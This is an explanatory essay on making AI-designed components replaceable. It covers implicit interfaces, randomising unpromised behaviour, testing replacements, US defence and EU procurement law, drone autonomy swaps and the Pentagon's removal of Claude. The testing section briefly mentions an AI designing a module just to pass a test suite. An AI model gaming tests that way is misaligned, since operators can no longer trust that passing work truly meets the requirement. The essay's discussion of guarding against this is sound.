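If two companies had designed the original modules, they would probably have read the phrase differently, discovered this in their first joint test, and added a clarifying sentence to the document. Much of what a good interface document contains is there because two groups of people misunderstood each other. An AI that designs both sides is much less likely to misunderstand itself, so its habits don't get written down. It may also be able to read the code for both modules, in which case it doesn't need the document.

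A shared designer also changes the arithmetic behind Hyrum's Law, which assumes that users choose independently. Suppose a component has 1,000 unpromised behaviours and 1,000 users, and each user has a 0.001 probability of relying on any given behaviour. On average, there will be 1,000 dependencies. If the users were designed independently, these dependencies will be spread across about 630 behaviours, usually with one or two users each. If one AI designed all the users identically, they will all rely on the same behaviours. On average there will be only one such behaviour, with 1,000 users relying on it.

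In the scattered case, almost any replacement component breaks something, but each difference affects only a few users, who can repair their own parts. In the identical case, most differences are harmless, but a harmful one stops everything at once. A real AI designer falls between these extremes because its choices vary with its instructions and the surrounding code.

Uniformity makes dependencies easier to document, because a single widespread dependency, once somebody has found it, is easier to write down than hundreds of rare ones. An AI can also produce far more documentation than most engineers have the patience to write, and an operator can ask it to list every assumption that each module makes about the other. This list should catch many of the gaps, but it is least reliable for choices so habitual that the AI doesn't treat them as assumptions.

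### Varying what the contract leaves open

One remedy is to deliberately vary behaviour that the interface does not promise, so that nobody can depend on it. *What Is Software Engineering?* notes that Go randomises the order in which programs read the entries of its hash tables, so a programmer who relies on a particular order discovers the mistake almost immediately. *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* recommends the same approach for anything outside the contract, and also recommends keeping the contract narrow.

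*Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes several such measures in LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. Some test builds of LLVM read hash tables backwards, and others shuffle a list before sorting it, so that items that rank equally come out in a different order each time. Sorting functions often don't guarantee any order for such items. The maintainers of LLVM's C++ library added a similar option because they wanted to replace a sorting method that could be extremely slow on some inputs. Google had found that a couple of thousand of its tests depended on how the existing sorting and selection functions ordered equally ranked items. Turning on the shuffle let programmers find and fix these tests before the sorting method was replaced.

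TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has a mechanism called GREASE that protects a different part of the contract. A browser begins a TLS connection by listing the options it supports, and the server must ignore any it doesn't recognise. For years browsers sent only familiar options, so servers that wrongly rejected unfamiliar ones went unnoticed until somebody tried to introduce a new version of TLS. With GREASE, browsers add meaningless values from a reserved set. A faulty server then fails at once, usually while its developers are testing it, instead of holding up an upgrade years later.

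Both methods would have helped with the batteries. If the AI's controllers had varied their recharging delay between 30 and 90 seconds from the start, the fan designer could not have counted on a 60-second rest, and early tests would have revealed the overheating cells. The same variation that keeps the controllers replaceable would also have spread out the return of demand, removing the 1,600-megawatt jump even if no controller was ever replaced.

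Randomness has limits. People can come to depend on the variation itself, and Google's book mentions programs that use the random order of hash tables as a crude source of random numbers. Engineers tracing a fault also need the same input to produce the same result, even where no contract requires it. LLVM therefore lets them fix the seed that controls many of these shuffles, and limits some of the variation to test builds. Hardware designers can do something similar by testing with parts made at both ends of the allowed tolerance, but they can't vary a component's shape or heat output every time someone switches it on. Designers also can't vary a behaviour unless they have noticed that the contract leaves it open.

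### Comparing implementations and building from the document

Running two implementations on the same inputs may reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. *Who Broke Me?* uses this kind of comparison to repair programs after a library update. Its tool, BBCFixer, runs a failing test with the old and new versions of the library, records every library call with its arguments and result, and then looks for calls whose results differ. If there are several, it prioritizes calls from the program's own code, especially from files named in the error message, and then selects the earliest, because that call may have caused the later differences.

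This narrows the search a great deal. Across 100 real breaks, the two versions of the library differed by a median of about 116,000 lines, but a failing test used a median of only five library functions. An AI agent given the comparison result and the relevant library changes repaired up to 17% more of the programs than an agent searching by itself. Chen and colleagues used fairly cheap AI models, so stronger ones might benefit less.

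Comparing versions reveals differences only for the inputs that someone tries, and existing tests are often a poor source of inputs. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) notes that programs' own tests frequently miss changes in a library's behaviour. It proposes recording the values and the sequence of calls that cross the boundary while those tests run, then using the record to infer which library behaviour the program relies on. For the battery modules, the operator could record a month of sensor readings and charge reports, then feed the same readings to the old and new versions. The gap between 0 and 10 at the lower limit would be obvious the first time a battery ran down. A receiver that switches on too late would go unnoticed unless the recording also included the timing of each message. Some effects appear only in trials with real systems.

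The most direct test of an interface document is to have a different designer build one side from the document alone. Phoenix Technologies did this in the 1980s with the start-up software of IBM's personal computer, mainly to avoid infringing IBM's copyright. One group studied IBM's code and wrote a specification, and another group that had never seen the code wrote a compatible version from that specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's protocols, requires at least two independent implementations that work together before a protocol can become a full Internet Standard.

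AI has made it much easier to produce a second design from the same requirements. One agent, for example, laid out a processor in 12 hours. A second agent with the same requirements and no access to the first design might well choose a different start address. A program written for one processor would then fail on the other, which would show that the requirements need to specify the start address.

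This works only if the second designer is independent. AI systems from different developers have learned from much of the same text and may fill a gap in the document with the same guess, so the gap goes unnoticed until a designer guesses differently. If the old component's code is public, an AI may have seen it in training and reproduce quirks that the document doesn't mention. The operator can reduce these risks by using several AI systems and at least one human engineer, and by asking each of them to list every point where they had to guess.

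Someone then has to fill the gaps, and the quickest way is to write down whatever the installed component does. This does little harm for the charge report, because either meaning of "percentage" works as long as everyone uses the same one. For the recharging delay, the operator should work out what the grid needs before looking at what the existing controllers do.

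## Securing the right to replace: contracts and law

An operator with a complete interface document may still be unable to replace a part if its contract forbids showing the document to anyone else. Engineers can improve the document at any time, but the right to share it is much easier to get before the operator chooses a supplier, while several bidders are still competing.

### What to obtain before the award

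Suppose the grid operator wants to replace the battery-care module in its 320 AI-designed controllers, but the supplier never handed over the interface documents. A rival would have to study the installed controllers and build an adapter for each site, at perhaps $25,000 a site, or $8 million. The supplier can therefore charge almost $8 million more than the rival's price for the module and still be cheaper overall. It can also ask nearly as much for the documents. A bidder who had asked for that sum in the original competition would probably have lost.

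The documents get harder to produce as time passes. Engineers change jobs, and an AI developer may retire the model that designed the part. Unless someone saved the requirements, the instructions to the AI and its design notes, nobody can look up why the recharging delay is 60 seconds.

The operator also needs permission to pass the documents to the supplier's rivals. In American defence contracts, "limited rights" generally let the government use technical data itself but not give the data to a competitor for manufacture. "Government purpose rights" let it share the data with other contractors for government work. A supplier that already has the contract has little reason to grant these broader rights, since doing so would mainly help a competitor. Any subcontractor that designed part of the controller may also have to agree.

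To test a replacement module, a rival also needs the acceptance tests, any simulator they run on, and recordings of how the old module behaved. The operator can easily collect these while the old modules are running, but nobody can make the recordings after the last one is scrapped.

Signing keys can make all of these rights useless. Many controllers load only software with a valid digital signature. If only the original supplier can sign, these controllers will reject a rival's module even if it fully meets the interface specification. The operator should either hold the signing keys or be able to make the supplier install new ones.

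Even with all this, the operator will need the old supplier's help during the changeover, both to answer the new designer's questions, since no document covers every implicit interface, and to keep the old modules running until the new ones are in. A supplier that has just lost the business won't be eager to assign its best engineers to this work. A contract can settle in advance the hours, the rates, the period and the total price of leaving. Otherwise the supplier sets that price when the operator has no alternative.

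### The American rules for weapons

The most developed legal requirements for replaceable parts are those for weapons in the United States. Sections 4401 to 4403 of title 10 of the US Code require defence programmes to use a "modular open system approach" as far as practicable. This requirement first covered major programmes that passed an early approval milestone after 1 January 2019, and Congress extended it to other defence programmes in 2021.

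Section 4401, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines the approach by four conditions:

- The design is modular, with defined interfaces between major systems and components.
- The programme verifies that the interfaces either comply with widely supported consensus standards, where suitable ones exist, or come with a prescribed set of interface documents.
- Components are severable, so that the military can add, remove or replace them throughout the system's life.
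- The programme complies with the separate rules on rights in technical data.

All of these conditions apply to a component, such as a circuit board, whether an AI or a human engineer designed it. The Air Force has used the approach for the autonomy software in its uncrewed aircraft.

The definition of a major component is close to Parnas's advice on what to hide. It includes any subsystem that is likely to change because of new technology or threats, or that the programme expects to replace. But it has no category for components whose design choices could add up across many installations, so the recharging delay would not qualify on that ground.

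Section 804 of the defence act for fiscal 2021 says contracts must require the supplier to deliver three interface documents: the interface's syntax and properties in machine-readable form, a machine-readable definition of how it relates to existing standards, and a description of what each element means.

The relation to existing standards can be a formula. Suppose a common battery standard reports charge as a percentage of total capacity, while the controllers report it as a percentage of the usable range, from 10% to 90% of that total. The conversion is then:

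usable charge = (total charge − 10) ÷ 0.8

A total charge of 10% becomes 0, 50% stays at 50, and 90% becomes 100. Software can use this formula to translate between a module that follows the standard and one that doesn't. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a tool that generates such translations, and section 804 lets programmes use it to meet the requirement. Congress also asked the Pentagon to evaluate whether the tool would make strict common standards unnecessary. The tool may do so for message formats, but it can translate only differences that somebody has written down, and it can't shorten a 60-second delay.

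Section 804 explicitly lists syntax and meaning but not resource use or behaviour on failure, though the term "properties" might cover timing. A buyer who asks only for the three listed items could receive a well-documented charge report with no rule for what happens when a sensor breaks.

The military departments must store the documents in repositories and give access to authorised outsiders, who may not pass them on without permission. A rival designer therefore doesn't have to ask the original supplier for them, as long as the government has the right to share them.

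Section 4402 requires an official to determine in writing, before Milestone B (the decision that starts full engineering development), that the programme has clearly defined interfaces and has arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property rights in them. Otherwise, there must be a written finding that the modular approach isn't practicable. The programme therefore has to address these rights while it can still bargain, although it need not receive them until the supplier has finished developing the main platform.

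### The December 2025 changes

Congress amended these rules in section 1832 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Public Law 119-60, which became law on 18 December 2025. The earlier wording of section 4403 in the U.S. Code required interfaces to incorporate commercial and consensus-based standards as far as practicable. The earlier section 4402 set a similar condition at Milestone B, except where such standards were unavailable or unsuitable.

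The new section 4403 drops that duty. As reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*, it requires adequately defined interfaces, with the documentation a third party needs to integrate its own parts. The Milestone B condition now refers to section 4401(a), according to PolicyRisk's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*.

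The definition in section 4401 hardly changed. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions* list only a corrected cross-reference for 2025. Machine-readable documents remain one way to comply, as they have been since 2021, and following a consensus standard remains another. The amended sections do not explicitly require interfaces to be non-proprietary. War on the Rocks, however, describes a strengthened definition that requires non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces. That description matches the Senate's earlier bill, as summarised in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, but Congress did not enact that wording.

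A supplier can now more easily satisfy the law with its own interface, as long as it documents the interface well enough for others to use. This probably helps replaceability where no good standard exists. It is less reassuring when one AI designer dominates, because every rival then has to match the interface that the AI chose. A supplier could comply by documenting the 60-second delay perfectly, since these sections don't require that the rest of the system need it.

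Congress may soon revise the rules again. The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Section 814 of the committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* covers both the modular approach and rights in technical data. Industry was still lobbying both chambers' committees in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent them its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of that year's spending bill, cites the measure by its bill number, S. 4784, and not as a public law, so the December 2025 text remained the one to follow.

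### How the rules have worked

*Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, covers 20 weapons programmes that started after Congress passed the first of these laws in 2016. Fourteen reported using the modular approach at least partly. Others cited barriers such as the added cost and time of the design work. None of the 20 had formally analysed the approach's costs and benefits, and most had left out some of the required planning elements.

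The figure of 14 comes from what programmes reported and from their planning documents. It doesn't show that anyone could replace a part in these weapons with another company's. No programme had a formal analysis to support its decision, whether it adopted the approach or rejected it as too expensive.

GAO made 14 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with them. GAO's 2026 status notes list three as implemented and 11 as open. The three were closed because the Navy published guidance in January 2025, the Pentagon in February and the Army in October. The Army and Air Force expect to finish much of their remaining work by March 2027. In August 2026 a Navy official told GAO that the Navy had received no dedicated funding for department-wide implementation.

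The Pentagon has moved away from what GAO asked for on costs and benefits. A representative told GAO in June 2026 that the department was not pursuing methods for estimating the costs of the approach and was instead trying to make it a core element of contract solicitations. The department also planned to stop setting such requirements in policy and to rely on a clear expectation from its leaders. This may get the approach into more contracts, but it won't help a programme decide which components are worth the expense of keeping replaceable.

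GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found worse problems in weapons already in service. It examined the F/A-18 and F-35 aircraft, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Missing data rights had left programmes dependent on single suppliers, which officials said can raise costs and lengthen repairs. The five cases show how little a buyer can do about missing rights late in a system's life, but GAO chose them by service and type of weapon, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

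The programmes did receive thousands of separate data products, but their staff struggled to check them for completeness and accuracy. An AI supplier could make this worse by producing far more documents than anyone can read. A better check is to have another designer build a part from the documents alone, as Phoenix Technologies did.

The law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights in the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but not in detailed manufacturing or process data, which repairs sometimes require. GAO suggested that Congress clarify the rule, but by September 2026 had found no congressional action. The Pentagon's updated guidebook for programmes already in service is due in July 2027.

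Both chambers considered a "right to repair" in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, but Congress dropped it after manufacturers raised concerns about losing intellectual property. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* quotes the negotiators, who blamed the Pentagon's data management and early planning rather than the law.

Section 805 of the final act requires the Pentagon to find out what data it has and what data its contracts entitle it to. If data that a contract already required are missing, the Pentagon must raise this with the contractor. If the contract did not require the missing data, the Pentagon must ask the contractor for options, such as paid access or a separately priced licence. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must consider escrow, in which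 a third party holds the data and releases them under agreed conditions.

This should recover some rights that the government had bought and forgotten about. For everything else, the Pentagon, like the operator facing an $8 million bill for adapters, will be negotiating with a supplier that knows its customer has no alternative.

### Rules for AI and digital services

The defence rules focus on the component, while newer rules on AI procurement mostly focus on the AI service. This difference matters a great deal when a company uses an AI to design something else.

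The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI systems, through terms on matters such as data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It does not cover national security systems, or AI that a contractor happens to use when the contract doesn't call for it. An agency that buys an AI design service would therefore get some help in switching away from it. But if the agency buys a controller that the manufacturer chose to design with AI, the memorandum does nothing to make the controller replaceable.

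In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed clause 552.239-7001 on AI systems. The draft gave the government ownership of the data it puts into an AI system and of the outputs. If an agency had an AI design a part directly, the design would be an output, and the agency could give it to another supplier. But owning a design doesn't guarantee that it is documented or has a clean interface. Contractors objected to several parts of the draft, and GSA extended the comment period. Unless GSA puts such terms into its contracts, an agency that wants them has to negotiate them itself.

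Under the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rights would help a company move its design files from one online AI design service to another, but they don't entitle it to the AI model or the provider's trade secrets.

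The Data Act already exempts custom-built cloud services from several of its rules on switching providers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules for custom-made services and smaller providers under older contracts. A company that pays for a tailored AI design service should therefore write its exit terms into the contract rather than rely on the Act.

A different part of the Act covers connected products, meaning devices that collect data and can transmit them. The battery controllers would probably qualify, so the operator could obtain the data they generate and share those data with a third party, such as a repair firm. However, the third party is not allowed to use the data to develop a competing connected product. This seriously limits anyone designing a replacement, because recordings from the old controllers are among the best evidence of how a new one must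 behave. The operator can avoid the problem by getting the manufacturer's permission in the original contract.

The EU's 2009 software directive is more useful to a rival designer. It allows a lawful user to decompile a program, turning its machine code back into something a programmer can read, if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. The user may decompile only the necessary parts, and only if the information is not already readily available. Nobody may use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression. A contract term that forbids this kind of decompiling is void. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in SAS Institute v World Programming that copyright in a program does not protect its functionality or the format of its data files.

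If an AI wrote a program with little human input, copyright may not stop a rival from copying it. Copyright generally requires human creativity, and an American appeals court held in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. But the supplier can still keep the code secret and restrict its customers by contract.

The directive's ban on such restrictions may not help those customers. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and the price-comparison company PR Aviation, the Court of Justice held that a similar set of user rights for databases doesn't apply to a database that has no legal protection, so its owner was free to restrict users by contract. A court could reason the same way about uncopyrighted software. A buyer of an AI-written program would then have a weaker right to decompile than a buyer of a human-written one. A contract clause permitting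 decompiling for interoperability would remove the doubt.

Decompiling also reveals only what the code does. A rival could find the 60-second delay this way but would not learn from the code that the fans depended on it.

| Rule | Does it reach a component that an AI designed? | Does it reach the AI service? |
|---|---|---|
| US Code, sections 4401–4403 | Yes, in weapon systems | Only if the service is part of the weapon system |
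| Memorandum M-25-22 | Only if the component is itself an AI system | Yes, outside national security systems |
| Draft GSA clause | Ownership of a design that the AI produces for an agency, but not its interface | Yes |
| Data Act, switching | Only if the component runs as a cloud service | Yes, if the customer uses it as a cloud service |
| Data Act, connected products | The data it generates, but not its design | No |
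| EU software directive | Yes, if it is software and copyright protects it | Rarely, because users of an online service have no copy to decompile |

Outside defence, these rules give the buyer of an AI-designed machine part very little protection, so the buyer has to rely almost entirely on its own contract.

### Cost, investment and security

Weapons programmes that avoided the modular approach often cited its cost. A buyer can roughly estimate whether the rights are worth paying for. Suppose the interface documents and sharing rights for the controllers cost $2 million and would save the operator $8 million if it changed supplier. They are worth buying if the chance of a change is above 25%.

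That sum omits the stronger bargaining position the operator gains even if it never switches designers, and it omits the costs to everyone else on the grid. If 1,600 megawatts of demand returns in one second and causes a blackout, much of the cost falls on neighbouring networks and their customers, who were not parties to the contract. An operator that considers only its own bills will therefore buy too little replaceability. This is a good argument for a legal requirement, though a requirement covering every part would force buyers to pay for documents nobody will ever use. A sensible rule would concentrate on components that one designer supplies in large numbers.

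Manufacturers worry more about intellectual property. A company may invest less in a better controller if it has to hand its work to competitors. The usual reply is that a rival needs only the interface. The operator can share the format and timing of the charge report without revealing how the module estimates the charge, where most of the valuable engineering is. The American rules partly reflect this, since the Milestone B condition covers rights in the interfaces rather than the whole design.

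AI weakens that reply somewhat. A capable AI designer with the interface document, the test suite and a sample unit might reproduce most of a module's behaviour in days, so disclosing the interface reveals more than it used to. But AI also makes the original design cheaper, and a supplier that spent less needs less protection to recover its investment, though testing and certification remain expensive. It seems fair to pay suppliers separately for interface rights, as section 805 contemplates for data the government did not originally buy.

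Security is the hardest objection to dismiss for infrastructure. An attacker can learn from an interface document which messages a controller accepts, and every additional supplier is another company that could be broken into. GAO notes that modular programmes may need extra planning for cybersecurity. The American repositories reduce the risk by restricting who sees the documents. A programme can also ask for an exemption from the rule that the Pentagon must publish its standards for modular contracts.

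Secrecy is weak protection for a device that an attacker can buy and take apart. Relying on one designer everywhere also creates a security risk, because a flaw in the AI's controller would probably exist at all 320 sites. An operator with the right to install another design can shut out an attacker without waiting for the original supplier to fix the flaw. The operator should still keep the signing keys secret, since whoever holds them can decide what runs on every controller.

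### Clauses to agree before signing

- The supplier delivers interface documents that cover syntax, meaning, timing, resource use, behaviour on failure and physical fit, and marks each document with its version.
- The supplier states which components an AI designed, which AI system it used, and where the AI made choices that the requirements left open.
- The buyer may give the interface documents to any competing designer, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and the supplier obtains the same permission from its subcontractors.
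- The buyer receives the acceptance tests, any simulator they need and the right to record the component in use. It may use all of these to develop a replacement.
- The buyer, or someone it chooses, may decompile and test the component for interoperability.
- The buyer controls the signing keys, or can require the supplier to install new ones within a set number of days.
- An escrow agent holds the design files, the requirements and the instructions given to the AI, and releases them if the supplier fails or stops supporting the component.
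- The supplier helps with a changeover for a fixed period at fixed rates, with a cap on the total cost of leaving.
- The buyer withholds part of the price until another designer has built a working part from the documents alone.

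## Testing a replacement and carrying out the swap

Even with good documents and the right to share them, an operator doesn't know whether a rival's module will work until it tests the module. It can run a conformance test, then a side-by-side run, then a swap test in a small part of the system. If these go well, it gets the new module recertified and makes the full change, while staying able to return to the old one. The early steps are cheaper, but some problems appear only in the later ones.

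### Testing a module before it controls anything

A conformance test checks whether a component meets the written interface. For the battery-care module, engineers would feed in sensor readings on a test bench and check the output against each rule in the interface document, such as the limit of 1.2 seconds between reports. A failure at this stage is easy to deal with, because engineers can see from the log which rule the module broke and nothing on the grid has changed. But the test covers only the written rules, so it misses implicit interfaces.

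In a side-by-side run, the old and new modules receive the same live readings, but only the old one controls the battery. Engineers compare the outputs. At one report per second, a single site produces almost 7.8 million pairs of reports in 90 days. Nearly all of them come from ordinary operation, so engineers also have to create rare conditions, for instance by unplugging a temperature sensor.

A side-by-side run can't show the effects of the new module's decisions, because the old module is still in control. If the new module would allow a higher charging current, for example, any overheating of the cells won't appear until the new module takes over.

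When a side-by-side run finds a problem, the two logs differ, and somebody has to decide which module is right. If the engineers always decide in favor of the old module, the new one will have to reproduce all of its behavior, including its mistakes. Matching logs don't prove the modules are right, since both designers may have made the same mistake.

### Who should write the tests

The quickest way to get a test suite is to ask the AI that designed the original controllers. It can run its own module on thousands of inputs and record the outputs as the expected answers. One of these will be that charging resumes after 60 seconds. A rival's controller that waits 45 seconds will fail the test, although no rule requires 60, and the operator's engineers may conclude that the design is faulty. The rival's easiest response is to change its delay to 60 seconds, which would preserve the 1,600-megawatt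 jump.

Such a suite can also be too lenient. If the original battery-care module always reported exactly once a second, its designer may never have thought to test slightly late reports. A replacement grid-response module could then pass every test and still treat a report that arrives after 1.1 seconds as a fault.

The operator should own the test suite and link each test to a rule in the interface document. If a test has no matching rule, the engineers have to decide whether the system needs the behaviour being tested. If it does, they add a rule to the document, and otherwise they delete the test. Running the suite on a second, independent design also helps. If only the original module passes a test, the other design may have a real fault, but the test may equally be checking for a quirk of the original module.

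Engineers can look for missing tests by deliberately breaking a working module. If they make 50 faulty versions and the test suite catches 45, it detects 90% of the faults they thought of. It probably detects a smaller share of all faults, since nobody wrote tests for the faults nobody thought of.

There is still a good argument for involving the original designer, because it can identify failures from the module's development that an outsider might take months to rediscover. The operator can treat its tests as suggestions and apply the same rule to them. The new designer shouldn't control the test suite either, and the operator should keep some of the tests secret so that an AI can't design a module just to pass them.

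### Replacing a few units first

In a swap test, the operator installs another designer's component and runs the whole system with it. Suppose it puts new controllers at 20 of the 320 sites for three months. These controllers make real decisions, so problems such as overheating cells can appear. Failures may show up far from the new part, perhaps as an alarm in a neighbouring substation, so engineers need to record how the surrounding equipment behaves before the swap to recognise them.

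A successful swap test can provide less evidence than it appears to. Suppose the grid's frequency dips 12 times in those three months and all 20 controllers respond correctly each time. That makes 240 correct responses, but because the controllers run the same software and experience the same dips, the operator has something closer to 12 independent trials. A fault that appears in any given dip with probability *p* stays hidden through all 12 with probability (1 − *p*)¹², so the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 22%. With 240 independent trials, that limit would be about 1.2%. Feeding artificial dips of different sizes to individual controllers would provide much better evidence.

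Cumulative influence is also hard to see in a small swap test. If the 20 new controllers all wait 45 seconds, they add 100 megawatts of demand in the same second, which a large grid can absorb. The operator sees no problem and installs the same controller at all 320 sites. After the next disturbance, 1,600 megawatts return together after 45 seconds instead of 60. The operator could have predicted this from the test, but only by recording the delay at each site, noticing that it never varied, and multiplying the 5 megawatts per site by 320.

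### Approval, the full change and a way back

Many systems need recertification, which means a safety or security authority must approve the changed system for use. Reviewers can catch problems that the operator overlooked or preferred to ignore. However, most of their evidence comes from the earlier tests, so they may miss the same problems those tests missed. A problem usually leads to a refusal or a delay, but one that the reviewers miss may later cause an accident involving an approved part.

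Approval also applies to a particular version. If approval takes a year and the designer improves its software every month, the operator always runs software at least a year old. Putting safety-critical functions in a separate module helps, because changes to the rest then need less review.

For the full swap, the operator can work in batches of perhaps 40 sites and check the whole grid's behaviour after each one. If the jump in demand after a disturbance starts to grow, the operator can stop before replacing the component at every site. The last batches will probably be the hardest, since engineers tend to leave the oldest and most unusual equipment until the end.

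The operator must be able to reverse the swap before starting it. That requires the old modules or a copy of their software, the keys to install it, and someone who still knows how it works. The operator also has to test the rollback, because the old software may not be able to read data that the new module has stored. A rollback that worked in the first month may fail in the sixth, after the old module's approval has lapsed or its supplier has closed the support line.

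### Swapping AI pilots on military drones

The US Air Force prepared for replacement before it had chosen a supplier. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the service eventually intends to field at least 1,000 of them, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). General Atomics built a prototype called the YFQ-42A, and Anduril built the YFQ-44A. The software that flies them is an AI system rather than an AI-designed part, but replacing it involves the same steps.

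The government-owned Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, divides this software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and stays with the airframe. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out a human pilot's instructions. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat". A-GRA standardises the connection between the two, so any compliant mission package should work on any compliant aircraft. A company can update its mission package without changing the software that makes the aircraft airworthy, which should make recertification much easier.

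The Air Force announced its first results on 12 February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software had flown the YFQ-42A earlier that month, carrying out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported the same day that Shield AI's Hivemind software was running on the YFQ-44A but had not yet flown it. In the Air Force's announcement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the work proved that the service was not locked into a single vendor. His claim was premature, because each package had worked with only one aircraft and the results did not show whether either would work with another.

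A real exchange followed on 24 February, when the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a designated point. Hivemind took over there and completed a series of test tasks. Without landing, the aircraft then switched to Anduril's own software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks. This is a good design for a swap test because the aircraft and conditions were nearly the same for both packages.

Still, Lattice came from the company that built the aircraft. Anduril's engineers know the aircraft's flight software well and could have relied on behaviour that A-GRA doesn't guarantee. Lattice also wasn't a candidate for the programme's first purchase, Increment 1, for which Sidekick and Hivemind were competing.

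It is unclear whether those two competitors have swapped aircraft. The programme's own page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, credits each with flying both companies' prototypes, citing Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. In that article, however, Ben Bradley of Shield AI says that Hivemind flies General Atomics' prototype in simulation. It has flown a real aircraft of an older General Atomics type, the MQ-20. In a later flight listed by Open Arsenal, Hivemind flew Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ aircraft through patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres before the aircraft returned to Northrop's own Prism software, so one of the two packages again came from the aircraft's maker.

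Estimates of how long a swap takes vary widely. Open Arsenal gives hours rather than months, while Bradley says that fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks. Anduril said in February that it had worked closely with Shield AI for several months, and Hivemind still hadn't flown the YFQ-44A. These figures probably measure different things, because switching between two packages already on board can take moments, while getting an unfamiliar package to work on an aircraft takes much longer, even with a standard interface.

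The flights also tested fairly basic abilities. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the aircraft, compared the software to a student pilot who first has to stay in the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. He also noted that packages meeting the same standard are not identical or equally good. Human pilots will have to learn how each one behaves and relearn some of it when the Air Force changes packages.

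*Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Air Force published A-GRA and a related standard for mission systems in July 2026. Publication should help companies outside the programme build compatible software. But Open Arsenal advertises that it can send new behaviour to the entire uncrewed fleet at once. If one package won most of the orders, one free choice in it could reach 1,000 aircraft in a single update. The Air Force could replace that package more easily than most buyers, but only after someone had noticed the choice.

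### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon had no replacement ready for Anthropic's Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the military's classified networks. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software.

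The order to remove Claude came out of a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not safe for these uses. Pentagon officials objected to a supplier limiting lawful military operations and worried that the software might refuse a task during a fight.

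Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and no later than 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for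 a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Swapping the model itself was the easy part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that removing one model and installing another was simple, and it puts the time at minutes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explained in the article that the military used Claude much like a chatbot, on top of existing software and unable to trigger weapons. Because the model receives and returns text, another model can accept the same request, though its answer may not be as good.

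The work around the model looked harder than replacing the model itself. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, and one source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers would also lose the AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data if they moved to another company's product.

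The change also disrupted daily work. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. Kahn was more concerned about staff who had spent months learning which of Claude's answers needed checking. With a new model, they might keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the new model's.

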